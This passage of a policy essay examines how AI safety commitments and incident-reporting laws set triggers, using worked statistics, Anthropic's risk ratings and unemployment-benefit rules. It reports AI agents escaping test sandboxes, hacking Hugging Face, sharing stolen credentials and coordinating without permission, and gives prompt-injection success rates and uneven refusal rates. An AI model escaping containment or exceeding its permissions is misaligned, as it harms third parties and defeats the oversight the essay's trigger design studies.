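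The bottom row of the table shows how a duty to report differs from a tripwire. An official gets the information, but no safeguard has to follow. California's office has to review each report and, from January 2027, produce an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and the governor, but it does not have to restrict any model. This was deliberate, because SB 53 exists to generate evidence for later policy, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains.

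A company could still use these laws to make a tripwire binding. Both states require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish. If a company wrote that it would suspend a category of tests after a specified incident, it would have to do so. In New York, a company that fails to follow its own framework or report an incident could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). But the company chooses the wording and can keep it vague.

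The Hugging Face breach may well not have been reportable in California. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the case by treating it as plainly outside the law, partly because the law excludes safety evaluations. The exclusion covers only tests that a developer designs to make a model deceive it, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reach "arguably no" with better reasoning. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply, and the breach would then have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company often cannot know that before it investigates, yet the point of a report is to start an investigation. Illinois has adopted the same definition.

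The EU code comes closer, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody gets hurt. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The model mainly responsible was also never meant for release.

### Waiting for the third report

Suppose two incidents happen each month, companies report one in five of them half a month later, and a safeguard comes into force at the third report. Reportable incidents then happen at an average rate of 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 a month, so the third takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 months on average. The reporting delay brings the expected wait to 8 months, by which time about 16 incidents have happened.

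In general, the expected wait is

*k* / (*λ* × *p*) + *d*

where *k* is the number of reports that fires the trigger, *λ* is the number of incidents a month, *p* is the share that companies report and *d* is the reporting delay in months.

| Change to the example | Expected wait | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 16 |
| Companies report within 3 days | 7.6 months | 15 |
| Companies report two in five | 4.3 months | 8 or 9 |
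| Companies report every incident | 2 months | 4 |
| The first report fires the trigger | 3 months | 6 |

The reporting deadline, which legislators have mostly argued about, hardly matters in this example. Shortening it from roughly California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours saves 12 days, while doubling the share of incidents that companies report saves almost four months. A designer with limited political influence should therefore prioritize a wider definition of an incident and audits that find unreported ones.

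The wait also varies a lot by chance, and about one time in six it would exceed a year. After three months, when six incidents have happened on average, there is a 37 percent chance that the regulator has received no reports. If the safeguard takes another six months to install, as in the earlier example of a slow developer, the expected total is 14 months, with 28 incidents in that time.

The one-in-five figure is invented, because nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. KQED reported in July that no official in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

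### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses tend to be more common than accidents and to start earlier, so a trigger that counts them can fire before any harm occurs.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines. In 1976, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and issues alerts about the hazards it finds. The regulator does not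 use the reports for enforcement, and someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

The same approach could have helped with the Hugging Face breach. A tripwire that stopped a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission would have fired in late May, six weeks before the breach. The condition is easy to log and needs no judgement about deception or catastrophic risk.

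In the worked example, suppose there are ten near misses for every incident, and companies report one in five near misses, with a delay of half a month. A trigger at ten near-miss reports would then fire after 3 months on average. That is as early as a trigger at the first incident report, but it would be based on ten events instead of one. It would fire even earlier if the near misses began before the incidents did.

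Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for AI law. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security, even if no one was harmed. For most events, a company could send a short notice at once and the details later, or combine several events in an anonymous periodic report. Regulators could adjust the definition of a reportable event as they learned which events matter. The proposal also covers models that companies use only internally, which is sensible given what happened this summer.

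Confidentiality will be harder to arrange than in aviation. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual model or test could identify the company, whereas thousands of flight crews can make the same error. The people who first see a near miss are also employees of these companies. California protects employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, but a few odd messages on a file service would hardly have qualified in May.

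Sharing near misses is also not enough. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model did so and then did more than it was asked. KQED mentions this as public knowledge, so other developers had a warning three months before the breach that models of this strength could escape. A near-miss system needs its own response, and because near misses are common, that response has to be easy to repeat, such as stopping the affected test until somebody explains what happened.

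### More reports or more incidents?

A count of reports also rises when reporting improves. Suppose the true number of incidents in the example falls from two a month to one, while the share that companies report rises from one in five to three in five. Reports go up by half, from 0.4 to 0.6 a month, even though incidents have halved. A trigger based on the count could penalize the companies that look hardest for problems, which would give them a reason to look less.

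Counts of reported incidents are hard to interpret, as the summer of 2026 showed. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Within weeks of the breach, Anthropic disclosed further cases and Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Incidents may well have become more frequent as models became more capable, but companies also had a new reason to search their logs and less reason to be embarrassed by what they found.

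Public databases add further problems. The AI Incident Database lists 12 reports for the single breach of Hugging Face, so a trigger that counted reports there would have fired four times over. An OECD monitor that labels news stories automatically filed Anthropic's August risk report as an incident or hazard (*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, 2026), so a company can add to the count by publishing an honest assessment. According to the monitor's AI-generated summary, Anthropic would not release its internal "Model 2" because of safety concerns, but Anthropic told Axios it was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release.

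NASA warns users of its aviation data that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. The reporting system works because analysts read the reports to find new hazards. Reported incidents can serve the same purpose in an AI safety commitment if a single sufficiently serious event triggers the response. Better reporting then only makes the response earlier.

Where a designer does need a count, an independent auditor can help estimate how many incidents the company is missing. Say the company's monitoring finds 12 escapes in a set of logs, the auditor finds 10 in the same logs, and 4 are on both lists. The auditor's 10 are a rough sample of all escapes, and the company found 4 of them, or 40 percent, so its 12 imply a total of about 30. If both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, the true total is higher than this estimate. The trigger can use the estimated total per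 hour of agent work, so that neither better reporting nor heavier use sets it off.

### Anthropic's change of rating

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In February 2026 it gave a "very low" rating to the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. On 14 August it raised the rating to "low", and SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

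On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after another company misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was intentionally given internet access. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

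Anthropic reacted within ten days of the second disclosure. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, it had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when the risk report came out. Raising a rating before finishing the review is the right order, since a company can lower the rating again later. But the timing was partly luck, because the next scheduled report could have been months away if the incidents had come to light in September. A company that wants ratings to work as triggers should revise them whenever a serious incident occurs.

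The new rating did not lead to a general slowdown (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Anthropic announced the practical changes separately on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had increased its monitoring, hardened the environments where it trains and tests models, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It later said it was also setting clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour, and when. These measures fit the incidents closely, and Anthropic could have tied them to the rating in advance, so that "very low" and "low" each had known consequences. Without that link, outsiders can tell from a change in the rating that Anthropic is more worried, but they can't tell what it must now do.

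### Where incident data is still needed

Incidents can correct estimates based on capability tests. Suppose a developer estimates from its tests that agents will escape in one run out of 100,000, then finds three escapes in 100,000 runs. That could be bad luck, since three or more escapes would happen about 8 percent of the time if the estimate were right. Five or more would happen less than once in 250 times, so the developer should conclude that the tests missed something and tighten its safeguards.

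A clean record can also support relaxing a safeguard, but only if monitoring is good. If monitors catch every escape and record none in 100,000 runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If they catch only one escape in five, that limit rises to about 15 in 100,000.

The Hugging Face breach showed that the hacking skills AISI had measured on simulated networks also work against a real company, so the danger was greater than the simulations had proved. OpenAI then built a test of how readily its models attack the infrastructure around them, and found that the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Much of the danger, however, came from running models without those protections.

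Incidents also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The breach was possible because agents working on separate tasks found each other, shared stolen credentials and divided up the work. OpenAI's evaluation measured whether an agent could exploit a piece of software, not whether agents would coordinate in this way.

A commitment can require a new test after every serious incident that existing tests failed to predict. Within a month, say, the developer would have to write a test that would have caught the problem, run it on its current models and add it to the set that every later model must pass. OpenAI did something close to this in retrospect, when its monitors showed that unauthorised communication between agents had been rising during a training run that produced the model behind the breach. A developer that tracked this rate during training could set a trigger on it and stop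 the next run before the agents reached anyone else's systems.

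## When an average hides the danger

A developer may have dozens of test scores, success rates and incident counts for one model, but must give a yes or no answer on whether a commitment has been triggered. The simplest way to get that answer is to combine the numbers into an average or a total and set a threshold for the result. The combined number can then stay below the threshold while one of the numbers in it rises to a dangerous level.

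### One skill among ten

Suppose a developer gives ten tests equal weight and promises new safeguards if the mean score rises by 10 points. A new model scores 80 percent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, up from 10 percent, and the other nine scores stay the same. The mean rises by 7 points, so the promise doesn't require new safeguards. A 7-point rise in every score would have moved the mean by the same amount, so someone who sees only the mean can't tell which happened. With 50 tests, the same jump would move the mean by only 1.4 points, so adding tests for more skills makes the trigger less sensitive to each one. Anthropic's capability index can hide a jump in one skill in much the same way.

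Averages are even less useful when the skills are steps in a single attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a break-in to a company's network into eight steps and gives each an illustrative chance of success, from 50 percent for running malicious code to 100 percent for reconnaissance. The mean is 75 percent, but the attacker has to complete all eight steps, and the chances multiply to 8.4 percent. If a model made the weakest step certain to succeed, the mean would rise by 6 points, while the chance of a complete break-in would double to almost 17 percent. A model that always completed seven steps but always failed the eighth would have a mean of 87.5 percent and would never complete the break-in alone.

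### Many attempts

A success rate per attempt is also an average. If an attack works with probability *p* and the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A trigger set at a 5 percent success rate per attempt would not fire.

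Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's test results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

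The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some targets are much easier to break than others and repeated attacks on the hard ones rarely help. A designer therefore has to measure success over many attempts, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. Newer models resist attacks much better. In a Gray Swan test, 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

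A public model also receives far more queries than any test can include, and the worst may be much more dangerous than the typical one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from a small test. It measures the probability *p* that each query produces a harmful answer, even if *p* is tiny, and extrapolates from the ten worst queries. In this method, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by a constant factor.

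Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75 again, it falls to 3.9 at 100,000 queries, and the worst of those would produce a harmful answer about 2 percent of the time. Repeated answers to one fixed query are independent, so someone who sent that query 100 times would have the 87 percent chance calculated above of getting at least one harmful answer.

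When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough for an early warning if the trigger has at least a tenfold margin. But the forecasts do not account for the way real attackers adapt.

### Who is asking, and where

Safeguards can also work well for some people and badly for others. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used almost 44,000 disguised requests in English and Portuguese to try to make 14 models write hate speech about 16 minority groups. Within a single model, the refusal rate differed by up to 42 percent between groups.

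The larger of two Qwen models refused 16 percent of the requests, compared with 2 percent for the smaller one. It refused 31 percent of requests targeting Black people, but only 7 percent of those targeting people with mental disabilities and 8 percent for physical disabilities. A developer that watched only the average would have seen an eightfold improvement and missed the new gap between groups. Brito and colleagues tested fairly small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini, so their numbers may not apply to current frontier models. They also found that extra training can reduce the problem. It raised one small model's refusal rate from 32 to 73 percent for a group they had left out of the training data.

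Language can matter as much. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful requests falls from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages. If 95 percent of a model's users write in English and the rest write in a language with a 45 percent refusal rate, the average is still almost 88 percent. An attacker can choose to write in that language, so the small number of ordinary users who do does little to reduce the risk.

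Developers have to test a model's safeguards in each language, because the weakest language isn't always the one they would expect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

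The software around a model can make an even bigger difference. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent. An average of the two settings would overstate the risk in the coding environment and understate it in the graphical interface.

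Some differences depend on the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), AI graders scored models' health advice for safety on a seven-point scale. They gave scores about one point lower when they knew the user was moderately vulnerable than when they knew nothing about the user.

### The $67.9 billion total

Totals can hide a danger just as averages do. To put companies' cyber thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the annual harm that a model would add. For each type of attack, they calculate

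expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they assume 16 million extra phishing attempts a year, of which 12 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. That comes to $19.2 billion. Ten types of attack add up to $67.9 billion.

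| Type of attack | Added harm per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion | 39% |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion | 34% |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger companies | $18.0 billion | 27% |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $0.01 billion | 0.01% |

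The common, low-value attacks in the first two rows make up about 73 percent of the total. The attacks that people fear most are in the last row and barely affect the total.

For critical infrastructure, the risk model assumes 1.2 extra attempts a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of success, and $3 billion in damage from each success. The expected harm is about $7 million a year. If a new AI model made success 100 times as likely, an attack would succeed about once every four years instead of once every 400, but the total expected harm in the risk model would rise by only $0.7 billion, or 1 percent. If better spam filters also stopped a tenth of the extra phishing that year, the total would fall.

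The total also depends little on the skill the researchers measured most directly. It is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes a simulated network intrusion, $55.9 billion for one that succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and $67.9 billion for one that succeeds in 60 percent. A trigger at $1 billion, the figure Anterola and colleagues use as a reference, would therefore have fired before any model could complete the intrusion and would give no further warning when one did.

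The inputs are weak, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the parameters to illustrate the method, and fitted the ten types of attack to an estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime (90 percent confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They call the dominance of low-value attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented half the added harm from the low-value attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They take the 60 percent success rate against larger companies from the simulation, although their eight-step calculation gives 8.4 percent.

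The 73 percent share therefore does not measure real cybercrime, but the arithmetic does not depend on the exact share. Any total that includes millions of small frauds will barely change even if a rare attack becomes much more likely.

### When only single incidents count

A legal definition can fail in the opposite way, by covering the large loss that a total hides but missing the small losses that make up most of the total. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk by its potential to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In the cyber model, one successful attack on critical infrastructure would exceed the financial limit. The 1.9 million extra phishing successes would do more than six times as much damage, but each costs only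 $10,000, far below the limit.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe two real cases of harm that builds up in this way. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The second figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors, since some of those people would have been unwell anyway. No single conversation could show whether it did either, which is a reason to look at rates across the whole population.

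Neither case would fit California's definition even if the law added incidents together, because the definition covers only weapons assistance, certain crimes and cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, and loss of control. A broader law could borrow from EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The Grok images would be easy to treat as one incident with one cause, but phishing attacks would be harder to group because the victims are scattered and may not know that AI was involved.

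Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so a trigger that fires whenever harm is present would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for these harms and responding to abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. They cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which severe potential for "disempowerment" appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 but became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A trigger based on sustained increases could have fired on that trend. The method needs shared definitions and continuous data, and only the developers have most of that data. Its baseline is also whatever level of harm existed at the start, so a designer should add an absolute limit.

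The distinction between sudden and gradual harm also matters for the largest risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a takeover by one superintelligent system with a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can't withstand a crisis. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests more ordinary routes to gradual harm, such as chatbots weakening people's independent judgement by constantly reassuring them. It presents these as possibilities to investigate, and they are still too vague to use as triggers.

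### Separate triggers and worst cases

The most direct remedy is to give each danger its own trigger. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues propose separate levels for carrying out multi-step operations, finding vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended networks without human help, rather than a trigger based on the dollar total. The lowest level applies once a model can complete a 32-step simulated intrusion at all within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens.

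Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid reacting to one lucky run. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to set off the trigger, however many runs fail. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would therefore set it off in 40 percent of ten-run tests and 92 percent of 50-run tests, so they are right to want developers to fix the number of runs in advance.

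The same applies to any score based on the best of many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that sampling more answers raises an attack's success rate, even though neither the attack nor the model has improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting results for several attempt counts. Near-identical attempts should not count as varied ones.

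Reliably measuring the score of the worst-protected group takes large samples. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests for each of 16 groups, and a tester sends 100 requests per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the 16 measured rates will be about 85 percent on average, so a trigger at 87 percent would usually give a false alarm. With 2,000 requests per group, the lowest rate would average about 89 percent. That takes 32,000 requests in total, and grading the answers is cheap if a computer does it but not if people do.

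### When any one trigger is enough

If each danger has its own trigger, the commitment also needs a rule for combining them. For catastrophic risks, the natural rule is that any one trigger is enough to activate the commitment, since a model that can help start a pandemic is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. But each added trigger raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of *k* independent triggers has a chance *f* of firing on a harmless model, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

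| Number of triggers | False alarm if each has a 5% chance | False alarm if each has a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |

Triggers that tend to fire together produce fewer false alarms than this, but a developer with ten triggers may still want to make each one harder to set off, as in the last column, and would then miss more real dangers. Suppose a dangerous model scores, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above a harmless one. Lowering a trigger's false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would reduce its chance of catching the dangerous model from 80 percent to 47 percent.

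A second test is usually a better solution. Suppose the developer keeps the 5 percent triggers but acts only when a repeat test confirms the first result. The ten triggers together then produce a false alarm 2.5 percent of the time, and each catches a dangerous model 65 percent of the time. The second test should use different questions, because a model that has memorised the first set will pass it again. If the safeguard imposes little burden, the developer can activate it as a precaution while waiting for the second result.

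Hospitals have tried calling a doctor based on a patient's total score and based on any single extreme vital sign. An early warning score gives a patient points for each abnormal vital sign, and nurses call a doctor when the total is high enough. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) calculated such scores for 511 frail older patients in Belgium. A total of 5 or more would have produced 459 alerts, about half of them before a real deterioration. Adding an alert whenever any one sign reached the maximum of 3 points would have raised the number to 773. For each extra deterioration caught, there would have been about 14 more alerts, 13 of them false. Baeyens and colleagues therefore recommend calling the doctor based on the total alone and rechecking the patient when a single sign is extreme.

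Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, reached the opposite conclusion at their hospital in the United States, where a single abnormal sign is enough to call the emergency team. They report that this system responds faster than a summed score and covers more kinds of problem. Staffing may explain some of the disagreement, since Baeyens and colleagues accept that a hospital with more nurses could reasonably tolerate more alarms.

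A total works fairly well for patients because a serious illness tends to disturb several vital signs at once. Dangerous AI capabilities don't necessarily rise together, so the case for adding them up is weaker. Refusals may be an exception, because *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that models refuse different types of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism. This makes it more reasonable to average refusal rates across types of harm, though not across languages.

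An aggregate is also better at detecting small improvements in many skills. Suppose a new model improves by 4 points on each of ten tests, and chance typically moves each result by about 3 points. If each test has a trigger at a 10-point rise, the chance that any of them fires is only about one in five. Chance moves the mean by only about 1 point, so a trigger at a 3-point rise in the mean would detect the improvement 85 percent of the time, and would fire on an unchanged model less than once in 1,000 rounds of testing. This matters most for automated AI research, which depends on many skills at once. A developer can add a trigger on the mean to the ten separate ones with almost no extra work, and if it publishes all ten scores, outsiders can check every trigger.

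## What automatic economic stabilisers show about trigger design

Governments have used formal triggers for much longer than AI companies have. An *automatic stabiliser* is a public programme that expands or contracts by formula when an economic indicator crosses a set level. Several of the best-documented programmes support unemployed workers in the United States. Their formulas and the monthly data behind them are public, so anyone can work out when a trigger would have switched on and off.

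### Why economists tie aid to formulas

A recession is hard to recognise while it is happening. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose dates for US recessions most economists use, announced only on 1 December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. Legislatures add further delay. Congress passed a tax rebate in late March 1975, the month a 16-month recession ended.

With a formula, legislators can argue about the size and timing of aid before a crisis, and what happens after that is determined by the data. Brookings (2019) published a book of such proposals, including federal support for state health programmes and infrastructure spending. The best known is by Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, who proposed cash payments.

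### The Sahm rule

Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed sending everyone a lump sum, whatever their income, early in a recession. The payments would add up to 0.7 percent of GDP. As The Hamilton Project explains, they would start once national unemployment, averaged over three months, stood half a percentage point or more above its lowest such average of the past year. In symbols, the rule fires when

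*A* − *L* ≥ 0.50

where *A* is the latest three-month average and *L* is the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. Averaging over three months keeps one odd survey result from setting it off.

Before the recession that began after December 2007, for example, the three-month average unemployment rate reached its low of 4.43 percent in May 2007, on today's revised figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

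| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise from the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 4.7% | 4.70% | 0.27 |
| December 2007 | 5.0% | 4.80% | 0.37 |
| January 2008 | 5.0% | 4.90% | 0.47 |
| February 2008 | 4.9% | 4.97% | 0.53 |

A fair test of a trigger has to use the figures people had at the time. In the revised data, the rule fires for February. That month's figure first came out in early March, almost nine months before the official announcement. But the figures published at the time were slightly lower, at 4.9 percent for January and 4.8 percent for February, and on those the rule would not have fired until later that spring.

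The rule fired during all eight US recessions between 1970 and 2020. It would have fired in August 1974, more than seven months before Congress passed its rebate. It gave few false alarms in those years, though the measure came right up to half a point in mid-2003, when the economy was already growing.

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in May 2024, 4.1 percent in June and 4.3 percent in July. The average of 4.13 percent was 0.53 points above the low of 3.6, which triggered the rule, but no recession followed. Sahm cautioned at the time that the signal might be misleading, because unemployment also rises when immigrants and people returning to the workforce start looking for jobs. If the payments had been law, the government would have sent out about $200 billion (0.7 percent of a $29 trillion economy) in response to a false alarm.

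The long record is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the eight recessions were already in the data when Sahm published the rule in 2019. A threshold chosen to fit those seven should fit them well. Since publication, the rule has detected one recession and given one false alarm. Almost any rule would have detected that recession, which came with the pandemic, because unemployment jumped from 4.4 percent to almost 15 percent in a month.

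In the last two recessions, Congress also acted before the unemployment figures would have triggered Sahm's payments, passing tax rebates in February 2008 and a very large relief package in March 2020. But it did badly at keeping the aid going, and the older US programme is more instructive on that problem.

### Extended Benefits

Regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2019). Extended Benefits, a programme dating from 1970, adds weeks when a state's unemployment is high. The federal government and the states normally split the cost equally.

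The default trigger uses the *insured unemployment rate*, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, a state must pay extra benefits if the rate over the past 13 weeks is at least 5 percent and is also at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. If either condition fails, the extra benefits stop.

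States may adopt alternative triggers, according to the Labor Department's brief *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021). One drops the comparison with earlier years but requires an insured unemployment rate of 6 percent. Another uses the *total unemployment rate*, a survey figure that counts everyone looking for work. That rate must reach 6.5 percent and be at least 110 percent of its level in the same three months of either of the previous two years.

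Because of these options, two states can have the same 7 percent unemployment while only the one that adopted the total-rate trigger pays extra benefits. A state that chooses a more sensitive trigger normally has to pay half of the extra cost, which is a reason to stay with the default. But the Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) found that the total-rate triggers it examined cover substantially more people who have run out of regular benefits than the insured-rate triggers do. A federal advisory council also made recommendations for the programme in 1994, which the Congressional Research Service was still discussing in 2014.

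### How aid stops while unemployment stays high

The comparison with earlier years is there to separate a new crisis from a state's usual level of unemployment. It works at the start of a recession and fails in a long one. Suppose a state has had 5 percent unemployment for years, and the rate then jumps to 9 percent and stays there. Under the total-rate option, this happens:

| Year at 9 percent | Compared with the lower of the previous two years | Extra benefits | If the state can look back three years |
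|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180% | On | On |
| Second | 180% | On | On |
| Third | 100% | Off | On |
| Fourth | 100% | Off | Off |

By the third year, unemployment has not fallen, but the high rate has become the baseline. After 2008, Congress temporarily let states compare against rates from three years back, and for a time it also paid the full cost of the extra benefits. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* records that Congress extended both measures through the end of 2013. A longer comparison only postpones the problem, as the last row shows.

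The insured rate can also fall while unemployment rises, because it counts only people claiming regular benefits. Someone who uses up all 26 weeks is no longer counted, even if still out of work. In a state with a million covered workers, 55,000 claimants make a rate of 5.5 percent. Suppose that over the next few months 20,000 of them exhaust their benefits, 10,000 newly laid-off workers start claiming and nobody finds a job. The state then has 65,000 people out of work but only 45,000 claimants. Its rate has fallen to 4.5 percent, so the extra benefits switch off just as the 20,000 who exhausted their regular benefits need them.

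During the pandemic, Minnesota's extended unemployment benefits switched on automatically in May 2020, when its insured unemployment rate passed 5 percent, and all but one of the other states followed that year. According to *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, the benefits then stopped in 33 states while long-term unemployment was elevated, "the opposite of what an automatic stabilizer should do".

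In bad recessions, Congress has added emergency programmes on top of the automatic ones, usually with an expiry date. This is a poor rule for ending aid because it takes no account of unemployment. According to Senator Bennet's office (2024), expanded benefits lapsed at one point after the 2008 crisis with unemployment close to 10 percent. The Economic Policy Institute counted the states where aid had ended but would have continued under a rule that kept it in place until the state's unemployment rate fell to a set level. With a cut-off of 6 percent, there were 27 such states in 2014 and 7 in 2016. With a cut-off of 5 percent, there were 37 and 21.

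*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026) describes what happened after a $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits expired in July 2020. The president announced a replacement on 8 August, but fewer than half the states had it running when the money ran out on 5 September. Congress agreed in December to extend the other pandemic programmes, and the president signed the extension hours before they lapsed, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their computers. Evermore, who works for a group that campaigns for more generous unemployment insurance, still considers the programmes a remarkable success overall because they paid 53 million people $850 billion.

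### Separate rules for on and off

Senate Democrats proposed in 2020 to keep the $600 supplement until a state's three-month average unemployment rate fell below 11 percent. The national average for May to July was about 11.5 percent, so on that measure the supplement ended too soon.

Reversing the rule that starts aid does not give a good rule for stopping it. The Sahm rule detects a rise in unemployment, so it stops signalling once unemployment has been high for about a year. By June 2010 its measure was back below the half-point threshold, with unemployment at 9.4 percent. Sahm's proposal therefore continues later payments only if unemployment has risen by at least 2 points in total.

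*Worker Relief And Security Act Specs*, also published in 2020, by Representative Beyer's office, would end the national emergency only when the three-month average unemployment rate had fallen for two straight months and was below 5.5 percent. Requiring both a direction and a level prevents aid from stopping because of a brief dip or because people have got used to a high plateau.

Setting the stop level below the start level also keeps a programme from switching on and off repeatedly. If a programme starts and stops at 5.5 percent, and unemployment goes 5.4, 5.6, 5.4, 5.6, the programme changes state every month. If it starts at 5.5 and stops at 5.0, it switches on once and stays on. Extended Benefits handles this more crudely, by making a state wait 13 weeks after one period of extra benefits before it can begin another. The wait protects administrators from constant changes, but if a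 second wave of layoffs arrives in week three, workers can't get extra benefits until the wait ends.

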